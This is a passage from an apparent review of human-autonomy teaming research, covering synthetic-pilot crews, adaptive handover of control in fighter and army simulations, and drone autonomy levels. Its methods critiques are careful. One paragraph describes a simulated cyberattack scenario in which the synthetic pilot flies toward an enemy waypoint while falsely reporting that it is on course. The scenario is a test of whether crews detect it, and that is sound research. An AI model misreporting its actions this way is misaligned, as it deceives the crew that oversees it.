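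The arrangement was reasonable, because live trials with boats and aircraft are expensive and potentially dangerous, and few organisers would hand them to someone who had just learned the system. But a modest change would have made the comparison much stronger. The experienced operator could have run the simulated mission as well, and the organisers could have built simulated copies of the three live cases. The same person would then have done the same mission with real and simulated vehicles, and any difference in response time would have been easier to attribute to the vehicles. Having the experts run the live missions under supervision would have been better still, though riskier.

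The experts' ratings have a related problem, because in the live trials they watched someone else work. An observer can judge whether a display is clear or a vehicle is useful, but can only roughly estimate the operator's mental effort. Six of the seven experts said that the concept had great value for future operations, and six thought that it could reduce the number of people needed. Their ratings of trust and teamwork varied more, and Pongracic and colleagues attributed this to the system's immaturity, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. These ratings covered observability, directability and predictability. According to Rowe and colleagues, operators reject automation that lacks these qualities. The experts therefore disagreed most about the problem that the laboratory had created its testbed to address. One otherwise positive expert said that people would need more practice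 with AIM before they were proficient with it and trusted it.

The planned measures included the accuracy of weapon engagements and the number of times a plan broke a policy or triggered the plan monitor, but Pongracic and colleagues give no figures for either. Both would have been especially interesting for a system that may one day direct weapons. An operator could complete 92% of a mission and still break several rules.

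The live trials showed that the equipment worked together, which is only the weaker kind of live check. One station directed vehicles from several countries, and software from 14 organisations ran as one system outdoors. Simulation alone could not have shown this, because the result depended on physical radio links, vehicle interfaces and the weather.

In October 2024 the Royal Navy (2024) reported that a further Autonomous Warrior exercise at Jervis Bay had used around 30 uncrewed systems and hundreds of personnel, and that Australia, Britain and the United States had practised controlling one another's vehicles. The 30 systems were spread over the whole exercise, so the figure isn't the number one person controlled. According to ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance* (2025), a single operator in a British trial in 2025 controlled three uncrewed air and land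 vehicles, and the trial was the first in Britain to show that soldiers could control such systems from crewed command vehicles. All three vehicles were real, so the proper comparison is with the six live vehicles of 2018 rather than with the 17. Even that comparison is loose, because the army was testing control from a command vehicle, while the scientists at Jervis Bay in 2018 were testing how large a mixed fleet one station could handle.

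## The Arizona State aircraft testbed: human crews with a synthetic pilot

An IMPACT operator supervises agents and approves their plans. Nancy Cooke, a researcher at Arizona State University, and her colleagues instead study agents that work as members of the crew. Their testbed simulates the ground station of a remotely piloted aircraft that photographs targets. Three people normally run the station, but in some experiments a program takes over as pilot. The other two cannot fly the aircraft, so they can influence this synthetic pilot only by sending it messages.

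### Three jobs and one photograph

The navigator plans the route and knows the type of the next waypoint, its speed and altitude limits, and how close the aircraft must get. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera and knows which altitude and speed are needed for a good picture. Each works at a separate station whose screens show different information, and they communicate by text chat. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

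Each photograph depends on three steps, which Cooke, Demir and McNeese call information, negotiation and feedback in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016). The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. The order matters because the pilot must know the navigator's limits before safely agreeing to an altitude, and must know that the photographer has finished before leaving the target.

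The crews' instruction sheets give examples of good and bad messages. In a good exchange, the navigator writes that the next waypoint, H-area, is a target with an airspeed range of 50 to 200, no altitude limit, and a radius of 5. The photographer asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet for H-area, takes the picture, and writes "Got the photo. Let's go."

In a bad exchange, the aircraft is still heading for H-area when the navigator writes that the next waypoint is SEL, an exit. The photographer then writes "Raise altitude above 3000", meaning for H-area, and the navigator adds that there are no restrictions, meaning at SEL. The pilot may climb for the wrong waypoint or conclude that the request to climb no longer applies. Both crew members knew their jobs and wrote nothing false, but the exchange failed because the navigator split one message in two and the photographer didn't name the waypoint.

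Cooke's group built a theory called interactive team cognition on cases like this. In this theory, a team's thinking consists of the interactions between its members, so researchers should study who tells whom what, and when, instead of adding up what each member knows. Researchers who take the older approach look for shared knowledge, assuming that people who understand the task in the same way will coordinate well. Interaction and knowledge are hard to separate in practice, since a navigator who sends the altitude limit early does so partly because they know the pilot needs it. But the theory has a practical advantage because messages, unlike knowledge, leave a timestamped record.

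### A pilot that did well with simulated colleagues

The US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the synthetic pilot in ACT-R, a framework for modelling human memory and reasoning in software. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could handle some misspellings and broken grammar, but the researchers had to give crews templates for their messages. They also warned crews in the instruction sheet that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as "H-area".

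The synthetic pilot first flew 120 test runs with simple software agents as crewmates and scored 889 on the scale for individual pilots. It later averaged only 608 with human crewmates, while novice human pilots averaged about 765. In military simulation terms, its score fell by about 280 points between the constructive test runs and the virtual experiment. The simple agents presumably sent clear messages at sensible times, which students under time pressure do not always do. A developer who relied on the test runs alone would have concluded that the software was better than a human novice.

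### Three kinds of pilot

The main experiment, published in the journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), compared three kinds of pilot across 30 crews, ten for each kind. The pilot was either the software, a participant as inexperienced as the other two crew members, or an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The 70 participants were students, and each crew flew five missions in a single seven-hour session.

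A crew started each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with an alarm or warning showing. A separate score, target-processing efficiency, started at 1,000 for each target. The crew lost one point for every second the aircraft spent inside the target's radius and 200 points for a missed photograph.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert experimenter |
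| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot had a slightly higher mission score than crews with a novice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were reliably slower or less successful at individual targets. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software performed comparably to all-human teams under normal conditions. But with ten crews in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

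The comparison also leaves out the synthetic pilot's worst failures. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with the crew even when the humans sent clear messages on time. The researchers treated the scores from these missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes sense for studying teamwork with a working agent, but the failures would matter to an air force considering such a pilot. Crews with the synthetic pilot also scored lower in the day's fifth mission than in the first, while crews with the expert improved over the first four.

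The expert made a surprisingly large difference. The navigator and photographer were novices in all three groups, yet crews with the expert scored about 150 points more than crews with a novice pilot. They also had about four times the odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the expert's well-timed messages, and suggest that a synthetic teammate with the same habits could train human crews without explicit teaching. But the individual scores show that the expert also flew better, which raises the mission score too. This experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the flying.

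Crews with the expert sent the most status updates without being asked, and crews with the synthetic pilot sent the fewest. The message counts only partly support Cooke and colleagues' description of the synthetic-pilot crews as "pulling" information (asking for it) more than "pushing" it (offering it). These crews repeated requests most often, but they asked few questions about each other's status, about 5.5 in the first mission compared with 14.2 in novice crews and 17.9 in expert crews. The other two groups asked fewer questions as the missions went on, presumably because their teammates had begun to supply the answers unprompted, while the number hardly changed in crews with the synthetic pilot.

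So these crews exchanged less information of both kinds, and they did not develop the habit of anticipating each other's needs. The instruction sheet may have helped lower the counts, since it advised the navigator to put everything into a single message. If the totals include the synthetic pilot's own messages, they are also lower because it rarely sends information unasked, even if its human crewmates write as much as usual.

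### Measuring coordination over time

Counts do not show whether a message came at the right moment. For this, Cooke's group calculates a score for each target from the times of the three steps:

coordination score = (time of feedback − time of information) / (time of feedback − time of negotiation)

If the navigator describes H-area at 0 seconds, the photographer and pilot negotiate the altitude at 40, and the photographer reports a good picture at 100, the score is 100/60, or about 1.7. If the photographer and pilot instead negotiate at 0 seconds, the navigator's details arrive at 60, and the good picture comes at 180, the score is 120/180, or about 0.7. A score below 1 means that the crew negotiated before it had the navigator's information. A very high score is not ideal either. The crew in the first example would have scored 20 if it had negotiated the altitude only five seconds before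 the picture.

Researchers can treat the scores for successive targets as a series and calculate its stability. They can also ignore the content of the messages, record which crew members sent one in each minute, and measure how much of that record consists of repeated patterns. Both methods treat the team as a dynamical system, one whose present state depends on its earlier states. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general framework.

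*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human Autonomy Teaming* (2019) applied such measures to the three kinds of crew. Crews with the synthetic pilot were rigid, crews with a novice were unstable, and crews with the expert were in between. The paper calls this middle state metastable, meaning that a crew keeps to a pattern but can leave it when circumstances change. Performance and situation awareness were best at this intermediate level of stability.

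The result is plausible because a rigid crew keeps sending its usual messages after the photographer's display has gone blank, while an unstable crew has to work out at every target who tells whom. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that when conditions changed, crews with the expert reorganised their messages, their use of the controls and the movement of the aircraft. Crews with a novice pilot changed what they did with the aircraft more than what they said to each other, and crews with the synthetic pilot changed least in all respects.

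However, the evidence that moderate stability causes good performance is weak. The moderately stable group was also the one with an expert pilot, who would probably have raised its score regardless of how stability affects performance. The stability measures can also mislead. If a crew writes nothing for ten minutes, its record is very regular, and the method that looks only at who sent messages would class the crew as rigid.

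Stability also depends on how a crew communicates. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues found that crews using text chat coordinated more stably than those using voice. The voice crews scored slightly higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message, whereas they heard speech immediately. A level of stability that works well over chat might therefore be too rigid over a radio, and nobody has established a target value that a commander could apply to a new crew.

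*Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions with Real-Time Coordination-Based Measures in Human-Autonomy Teams* reviews measures that could give teams feedback while they work. David and colleagues (2026) argue that resilient teams respond to disruption by developing new coordination patterns and adapting old ones. On this view, a record of when the pattern changed and whether the change helped is more informative than a single figure for stability.

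### Hidden people as pilots

Most of the group's experiments on working with a machine did not use the synthetic pilot software. In one experiment with 20 crews, the pilot was an ordinary participant in another room, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was a computer. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports a preliminary impression that these crews ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely.

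The full analysis by Cooke and colleagues doesn't support this. Both groups sent about the same number of messages, and people told that the pilot was a computer liked it more. They also made more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers interpret as a need to control the machine. That difference was not statistically reliable, so the interpretation is a guess. When the researchers later asked whether they had ever suspected a human pilot, 90% of the people in the "computer" group said yes. The leading question probably inflated the figure, but it is still a concern for a method that depends on deception.

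In later experiments the hidden pilot was a trained researcher who followed a script and imitated the limited language of the real software. Cooke explained in a 2019 talk that using a hidden person lets the needs of the team guide the agent's development. A person can also fail in the same way at the same point for every crew, which is hard to arrange with real software. The script makes the pilot less sensible than an ordinary human, which reduces the main danger of the Wizard of Oz method. Someone still has to decide how a realistic agent would fail.

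### When the aircraft or the pilot fails

The group distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an automation failure, equipment breaks, so that, for example, the photographer's screen stops showing flight information or the photographer's messages no longer reach the pilot. In an autonomy failure, the synthetic pilot malfunctions. It may repeatedly ask for information it has already received, or apply the wrong altitude. The most alarming case is a simulated cyberattack, in which the pilot flies towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it is on course. The crew must notice the contradiction and alert an intelligence officer, played by an experimenter.

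Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, analysed an experiment in which 22 crews flew ten missions with a hidden researcher as pilot, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures, and the last included the cyberattack. To find out whether successful crews experimented more with their communication, Lematta counted messages that were new in content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine messages about targets.

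The five best crews sent about 46 such messages per mission, the seven middling crews about 22, and the seven worst crews about 36. The best crews did not reliably send more than the worst, so these counts don't clearly support the idea. A new kind of message can be a clever way around a broken display or a sign that the crew is floundering, and the count includes both. New messages became less common as crews gained experience, then more common again in the final mission. This fits the view that people improvise when routine stops working, but it does not show that improvising helped.

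*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* compared good and poor crews in the same testbed, again with a hidden person as the pilot. The good crews were better at adjusting their communication to the complexity of the failure. Requests for information were especially important to success during failures. This complicates the earlier lesson that good teams push information and seldom need to pull it. When a display fails, teammates with working screens may not know what information is missing, so the person who needs it has to ask.

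### Training thirty crews

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a short period of training could prepare crews for such failures. Thirty crews, each with two participants and a hidden researcher as pilot, received one of three kinds of training and then flew five missions. All 30 had slides and a practice mission, and the differences between the groups were small:

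- In control training, crews learned the basic task, and the pilot waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting information about a target.
- In coordination training, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, so that crews would get used to exchanging information early. The slides also encouraged them to share it.
- In trust-calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to respond, and an experimenter told the crew to send the message again.

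After practice, the pilot followed the same script with every crew, so any lasting difference had to come from the training and not from better flying during the missions. This improves on the comparison with the expert pilot.

Crews given coordination training overcame more autonomy failures (a faulty synthetic pilot) than the control group, but the training made no difference to automation failures (broken equipment). Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with automation failures and trust-calibration training to help with autonomy failures, and neither prediction was right. The coordination-trained crews also processed targets more efficiently than the control group and had the highest ratio of information offered to information requested. An earlier conference paper, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming* by Johnson, Demir and colleagues,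 reported that all three groups requested information equally often, so the higher ratio came from offering more, which the training had encouraged.

The researchers call this effect entrainment: one member's timing influences everyone else's. If it is real, an agent could improve a crew through good habits or make the humans worse at talking to each other through poor ones. Crews with the synthetic pilot never learned to anticipate one another, which is consistent with entrainment. But the coordination training slides also told people to share essential information, so the pilot's example may not account for all of the improvement.

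A second experiment is also needed because the result was not the predicted one and the analysis covered only three autonomy failures per crew, or at most 30 for each kind of training. The test of target efficiency also appears to treat more than 900 targets as independent, although they came from only 30 crews. Efficiency scores for targets photographed by the same crew tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published figure.

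Trust-calibration training affected what people said about the pilot but not how well they handled its failures. By the last mission, crews who had been warned about mistakes agreed more strongly than other crews with the statement "I trusted the pilot". A longer questionnaire showed no reliable difference. Johnson and colleagues interpret the first result as better-calibrated trust. It might equally be excessive trust, because the pilot failed equally often in every group and the warned crews coped no better. The crews also could not show calibrated trust by stepping in when the pilot was wrong, because they had no way to take over the controls.

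Coordination training did not help crews deal with broken equipment, which agrees with an older result. *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) summarises a 2010 experiment by Jamie Gorman, Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen that compared three ways to prepare all-human teams for new conditions. In one group, teammates learned each other's jobs. Another group practised a fixed procedure, and a third practised while the experimenters disrupted their usual ways of coordinating. The third group adapted best and the fixed-procedure group worst. Johnson's coordination training taught a single routine more thoroughly, so it gave crews no practice in finding a way round a broken link.

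Procedures can still help. In Kim's experiment, 22 teams carried out a simulated combat-vehicle mission, some with detailed instructions on who should do what and others left to work it out. The detailed instructions improved awareness of artillery calls but made no difference on the other measures of situation awareness. A reasonable training programme would probably teach the routine first and then disrupt it.

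### From students to trained crews

Cooke and colleagues justify the testbed as realistic because its task reproduces the teamwork of operating an unmanned aircraft, in which people with different information must combine it in time. For the three-step sequence in their model of good coordination, they cite a 2007 paper by Cooke and others on experienced command-and-control teams, so the model does not come only from students. This is a fair defence of the claim that information has to arrive in the right order, since a trained pilot needs to be told the altitude limit as much as a student does.

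The numbers from student crews may not carry over to military crews. A student crew works together for less than a day, while a military crew has standard phrases, a chain of command and months of practice together. Trained crews might gain nothing from 40 minutes of coordination training because they already send information without being asked, or they might gain more because they have attention to spare. Danger could also change the results. Students only lose points if the aircraft flies to an enemy waypoint, but a real crew might lose the aircraft, have to explain why, and never trust the agent again.

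Johnson and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small to detect some effects, that their agent did not learn, and that results from one kind of human-autonomy team may not apply to another. They do not claim that students represent trained crews. The age of the real software is another limitation. Current language models can easily interpret "haere" as a misspelling, so the templates and some of the misunderstandings belong to an earlier generation of agents. However, fluent language alone doesn't ensure that a newer agent would tell the photographer about a change of altitude before being asked.

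Researchers could check some of this in the field, where Brewer and colleagues have already measured trust. As an intermediate step, they could bring experienced drone crews into the Arizona State testbed, give half of them the coordination training, and run the same scripted failures. If the trained half again coped better with a faulty synthetic pilot, inexperience could no longer explain the result, although the crews would still face no danger.

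## STAR-SKY and related experiments on shifting control between human and machine

The Arizona State crews had no way to take the controls from a faulty synthetic pilot. A real crew would need one, and the designers would have to determine who decides when control shifts. Suppose a fighter pilot is flying low between missile sites when a radio message arrives with new target coordinates. A machine could hold the altitude and heading while the pilot writes them down. The pilot could switch the machine on (adaptable autonomy), or the machine could take over by itself (adaptive autonomy). Between these two options, the machine could offer to take over and wait for the pilot's answer.

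STAR-SKY is a flight simulator testbed for comparing ways of shifting control between human and machine. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe it and give the first results in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. The team came from the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

### Three ways to fly a strike mission

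The participant flies a simulated Rafale, a French fighter. A written order describes a fictional war between two states and lists the targets, the no-fly zones, the range of the enemy's missiles and a neutral country that the aircraft must not enter. The pilot has to hit several ground targets under time pressure, refuel in the air after the second strike, handle the radio and use information from a drone to mark a map. Participants train with ten minutes of free flight over the Grand Canyon and ten minutes on a simplified mission.

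Participants flew the mission in three modes:

- In the unaided mode, they did all the flying.
- In the autopilot mode, they could switch on a simple autopilot that controlled altitude and heading.
- In the agent mode, software recommended a takeover, which they could accept or refuse. The agent could then control altitude and heading and fly the aircraft to its next goal.

| Average result | Unaided | Autopilot | Agent |
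| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and lowered workload. They present the work as a pilot study, give no significance tests, and do not state how many people took part or whether any were qualified pilots.

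The averages suggest that the study had four participants. The unrounded workload figures of 14.37, 13.37 and 12.62 look like multiples of one-eighth with the last digit cut off, and the missed strikes match 8, 3 and 2 targets out of 24. Eight flights in each mode, with three targets per flight, would produce both patterns. Each participant flew every mode twice, so eight flights would mean four participants. If this inference is right, participants missed only one fewer target with the agent than with the autopilot.

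The agent also differed from the autopilot in two ways: it offered help unprompted and could fly to the next goal. A pilot might have done just as well with a more capable autopilot and no recommendations. The experimenters would have to give both modes the same flying ability to find out whether the recommendations help.

They would also need to report how often the agent recommended a takeover and how often the pilot agreed. A pilot who accepts every offer within a second is barely making a decision, and refusing every offer means flying unaided with an added distraction. Paul and colleagues suggest the share of takeovers as a measure for future experiments.

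### What practice alone could produce

The order of the flights is a bigger problem. Paul and colleagues list it as unaided, autopilot, agent, repeated once, and they mention no other order for any participant. The mission was the same each time apart from details such as map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies. If everyone flew in the listed order, participants always had two more flights of practice before the agent flight than before the unaided flight in the same round.

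Practice alone could produce almost the same averages as those published, which were 64.4% for unaided flights, 81.3% with the autopilot and 88.8% with the agent. A hypothetical pilot who improved only through practice, unaffected by either aid, might score 40, 74, 87, 88, 89 and 90% on the six flights. Those scores average 64% for the two unaided flights (first and fourth), 81.5% for the two with the autopilot (second and fifth) and 88.5% for the two with the agent (third and sixth).

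The example shows that practice could explain the whole gain in performance, but only if performance improved very steeply between the first two flights. Practice is a more convincing explanation for the workload results. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested 40 military aircrew at the same French academy. Participants flew a low-level route in a virtual-reality fighter while judging targets proposed by drones, then flew it again a day later in the opposite direction. Between the flights, 18 of them practised the target judgements on a computer for 45 minutes, and the other 22 did not.

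The 22 participants without training rated their workload at 14.4 on the first flight and 13.2 on the second, using a shortened form of STAR-SKY's questionnaire. One repetition therefore lowered workload by 1.2 points with no change in the help they received, compared with a difference of about 1.8 points between the unaided and agent modes in STAR-SKY. The untrained group also answered faster the second time, in 7.1 seconds instead of 7.9, but its drop in errors from 51% to 43% narrowly missed statistical significance. If STAR-SKY's participants learned at a similar pace, practice could explain most of their drop in workload but probably not all of their gain in performance.

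Practice is a less obvious explanation for the rise in alertness, because people usually tire over six flights. But the agent's novelty could have made participants more alert, and with perhaps four participants, one enthusiast could raise the average considerably.

### Separating practice from help

The difference between two modes has two parts:

agent average − unaided average = effect of the agent + (practice before agent flights − practice before unaided flights)

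Counterbalancing means varying the order between participants so that the part in brackets comes to zero. Three modes have six possible orders. An experimenter could recruit 12 pilots, assign two to each order, and have everyone fly a second round in reverse. One pilot's sequence would be unaided, autopilot, agent, agent, autopilot, unaided. Each mode would occupy each of the six positions equally often, so practice would raise all three averages by the same amount.

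Reversing the order of the modes in a single pilot's second round cancels the effect of steady improvement. But people often improve most between their first and second attempts, so the mode tested first would still be at a disadvantage.

*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes a more carefully controlled experiment. Software made a flying exercise easier or harder according to the pilot's measured workload, and the researchers compared this with exercises that became harder in fixed steps. They counterbalanced the order of the two conditions and gave each pilot a different manoeuvre in each, either slowing from 180 to 110 knots or flying a full turn, so what a pilot learned from one manoeuvre would be of limited use in the other. They didn't tell the pilots how the conditions differed until afterwards.

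Scores from individual STAR-SKY flights could partly test whether practice explains any better performance with the agent, without new flights. The first agent flight came third and the second unaided flight came fourth, so participants had more practice by the unaided flight. If they still did better with the agent, practice is unlikely to be the reason. Paul and colleagues published only the average of each pair of flights.

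### Four drones at four levels

The drone experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* is better evidence that more autonomy can reduce workload, because it rotated the order of its four conditions and had 41 participants in the final analysis. It compared average accuracy, workload and stress as the drones took over more of the labelling.

| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
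| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness of the condition (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto did not differ reliably on the first three measures, but both showed reliable gains over the other two levels. The gain in accuracy was only about one more target per mission. Practice did not cause these gains and may have reduced them, because the only practice mission was in the manual condition.

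Under veto, participants overlooked wrong labels and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed, although they had the least work to do. They found the most under advice and consent. Their trust ratings did not differ reliably between levels. One participant said of veto, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me".

Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for identifying targets because it relieved the operator almost as much as veto and kept them checking. The level stayed the same throughout each mission, so the experiment shows what each level is like once the operator is used to it. A system that switched from advice to consent when the mission got busy might reduce the operator's workload by about seven points, but noticing the switch and remembering the current level would add some of that workload back.

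### Help triggered by a commander's eyes

The convoy experiment by Jei and colleagues used a system that adapted during the mission by adding visual cues when an eye-tracker showed that the commander had missed an important event. Each of the 25 participants commanded one mission with this aid and one without. A score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), mission time (35%) and the reporting of air strikes that came too late (15%).

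Scores were reliably higher with the aid overall, but the improvement was clear only among participants who did the unaided mission first. Those who started with the aid scored about the same in both missions.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the aid may work best for people who already know the task, but practice would explain the results equally well and more simply. If the aid adds *a* to a score and having already flown one mission adds *p*, people who had the aid second scored *a* + *p* higher with it than without it. People who had it first scored only *a* − *p* higher with it, because practice raised their unaided score. If *a* − *p* is close to zero, the aid and one mission's practice were worth about the same. On this reading, the aid helps beginners too, but practice hides the benefit in the half of the group that had the aid first.

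Comparing only first missions would help decide between these explanations, because nobody had yet practiced the scenario beyond the training. But that would leave only about 12 people on each side, and Jei and colleagues call for a new experiment with separate groups.

The aid did not make decisions faster. After an interruption, commanders took a median of 4 seconds to make a simple decision without the aid and 5 with it. Complex decisions took 11 seconds without the aid and 7 with it, but the times varied so much that this difference was not reliable. The cues did not annoy anyone, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. This suggests that the cues were not distracting, but it also makes it harder to know how the aid raised the score.

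*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), a follow-up with 35 participants, compared the visual cues alone with the same cues plus a beep and a spoken message. Adding sound raised scores by about nine points out of 100. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers had built their statistical model by adding and removing variables until the fit stopped improving, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Every mission included some form of aid, so the follow-up can't confirm that the visual cues are better than no aid.

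Its clearest finding is that commanders noticed 64.3% of major events before the aid stepped in when it used sound, compared with 45.8% when it did not. The beep played only after a lapse, so it must have affected how people watched for later events. It may have made them more alert, as Jei and colleagues suggest, or they may have wanted to avoid hearing it again. Yet the aid stepped in equally often in both conditions, because it also responded when a commander saw an event and did nothing. Commanders with sound saw more but did not act sooner, and the researchers propose that a future version recommend a response.

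The eye-tracker covered mainly the central map, so the software could not properly judge attention to the other screens. An operator can also look at something without understanding it. Misjudging the operator's attention or understanding matters little when it only causes an unnecessary blinking box, but it would matter much more if the software took over the drones when the operator's gaze wandered.

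### The case for leaving the choice to the human

The most direct test of who should decide when control shifts comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 qualified army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. Software could take over any task but performed it imperfectly, with a target score of 85% on the drifting circle and 80% on the other three.

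The software estimated the aviator's workload and compared it with an upper and a lower limit. In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red when the software suggested handing over a task and green when it suggested taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the software moved the tasks itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse the change. Each aviator worked under both conditions, with and without an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and its limits. The four sessions lasted ten minutes each and were run in counterbalanced order.

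| Average result | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Noticing its current state (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Radio task score | 62 | 77 | 48 | 41 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 62 | 60 | 61 | 62 |

Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the decision to shift control themselves. The effect may be large partly because one question asked which tasks the software had recently controlled, which is easier to remember after making the switch oneself. On questions about what the displays showed at that moment, average scores were slightly better in the forced condition.

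The radio scores suggest that the aviators chose sensibly. With the panel they averaged 77, close to the software's target of 80, so they probably left the radio to the machine for much of the session, an option the forced system did not give them.

Vogl and colleagues also found higher trust in the voluntary condition, using a measure that combined questionnaires and behaviour. Ratings of the software's performance barely differed, at 4.1 and 4.2 out of 7 in the voluntary sessions and 3.9 and 4.0 in the forced ones. The behavioural part included how much the aviators looked at tasks the machine was doing. They looked less in the voluntary condition, which could mean they trusted the machine or had handed over tasks that needed little watching.

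The extra panel raised workload on a combined measure, although the questionnaire ratings hardly changed. In the IMPACT studies, by contrast, explanations helped people without adding to their workload. The difference may reflect how the displays were used. The IMPACT agent explained a plan when the operator had to judge it, whereas the army panel stayed on the screen throughout and gave a busy person one more thing to watch. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing such information only on demand or in certain phases of a mission. But giving people that choice may not improve their decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who chose how much the automation explained were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting.

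### The case for letting the system adjust itself

The argument against relying on the human to shift control is that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it. An overloaded pilot may not notice an offer of help, and even a simple suggestion adds another decision to make. An unconscious pilot can't accept the offer. An automatic system avoids these problems and can also return work to someone whose attention is drifting.

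Across the studies covered in *Teaming with Technology*, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when the system responded to events or to the person's state, made its changes visible, and let the person override them quickly. The army's forced condition had no override, so its poor results are stronger evidence against a system that nobody can refuse than against one that acts first and accepts a veto.

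In another respect, the army experiment favored the forced system. The software calculated workload from a model of the tasks, rather than from the aviator's heart rate or brain activity, and read the mission script to predict the next five seconds. A real cockpit has no script, and physiological signals are noisy and vary between people. Forced handovers did badly here even with advance knowledge, although the model described a typical person and may have fitted some aviators poorly.

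### A handover at the wrong moment

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a control interface for drone fleets, counts changes of control among the most demanding events for a supervisor and names two typical failures. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has stopped following the task can't step in quickly. In the Rafale mission, a pilot who has spent two minutes on the radio and doesn't know the current altitude might be handed control by the agent just before a zone with a lower altitude limit. The other is mode error, in which a person is mistaken about which mode the system is in, so it does something they didn't expect. A pilot who thinks the agent is still flying may let the aircraft drift towards a missile site, with neither of them steering.

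Automatic systems can also switch a task back and forth between pilot and software. Suppose the software takes over a task whenever the pilot's workload exceeds 60, and the task accounts for 15 points. At 65, the software takes the task and workload falls to 50. Since 50 is below the limit, the software gives the task back, workload returns to 65, and the cycle repeats. A separate lower limit of 40 for returning the task would stop this, because the software would keep the task until the mission became quieter. The army system had two limits for this kind of control, but with two limits a pilot may have to wait to take back work they are ready for.

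Air traffic control has the same problem. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe CODA, a digital assistant they designed with the help of workshops with experienced controllers. CODA has three modes: it only monitors and informs in the first, recommends an action and waits for confirmation in the second, and starts an action that the controller can veto in the third. The software chooses the mode based on the traffic, the controller's tasks and an estimate of the controller's readiness, including predictions for the near future. It may take over only supporting tasks, and the controller always remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart, which limits the damage from a badly timed switch. The paper does not test whether controllers perform better with CODA.

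The drone experiment comes closest to comparing a machine that asks before acting with one that acts unless the operator vetoes it. When the machine asked first, operators caught more of its mistakes, and their workload did not reliably increase. That favours asking whenever there is time for an answer. But commanders in the first convoy experiment typically needed between 4 and 11 seconds for their first decision after an interruption, so a machine that had to act within three seconds would often have to act without an answer. Paul and colleagues allow for this in STAR, the task-sharing system behind STAR-SKY, which may eventually take control without the pilot's agreement when time is very short. Their pilot study did not test that mode.

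## OFFSET: one commander with a swarm of real and virtual robots

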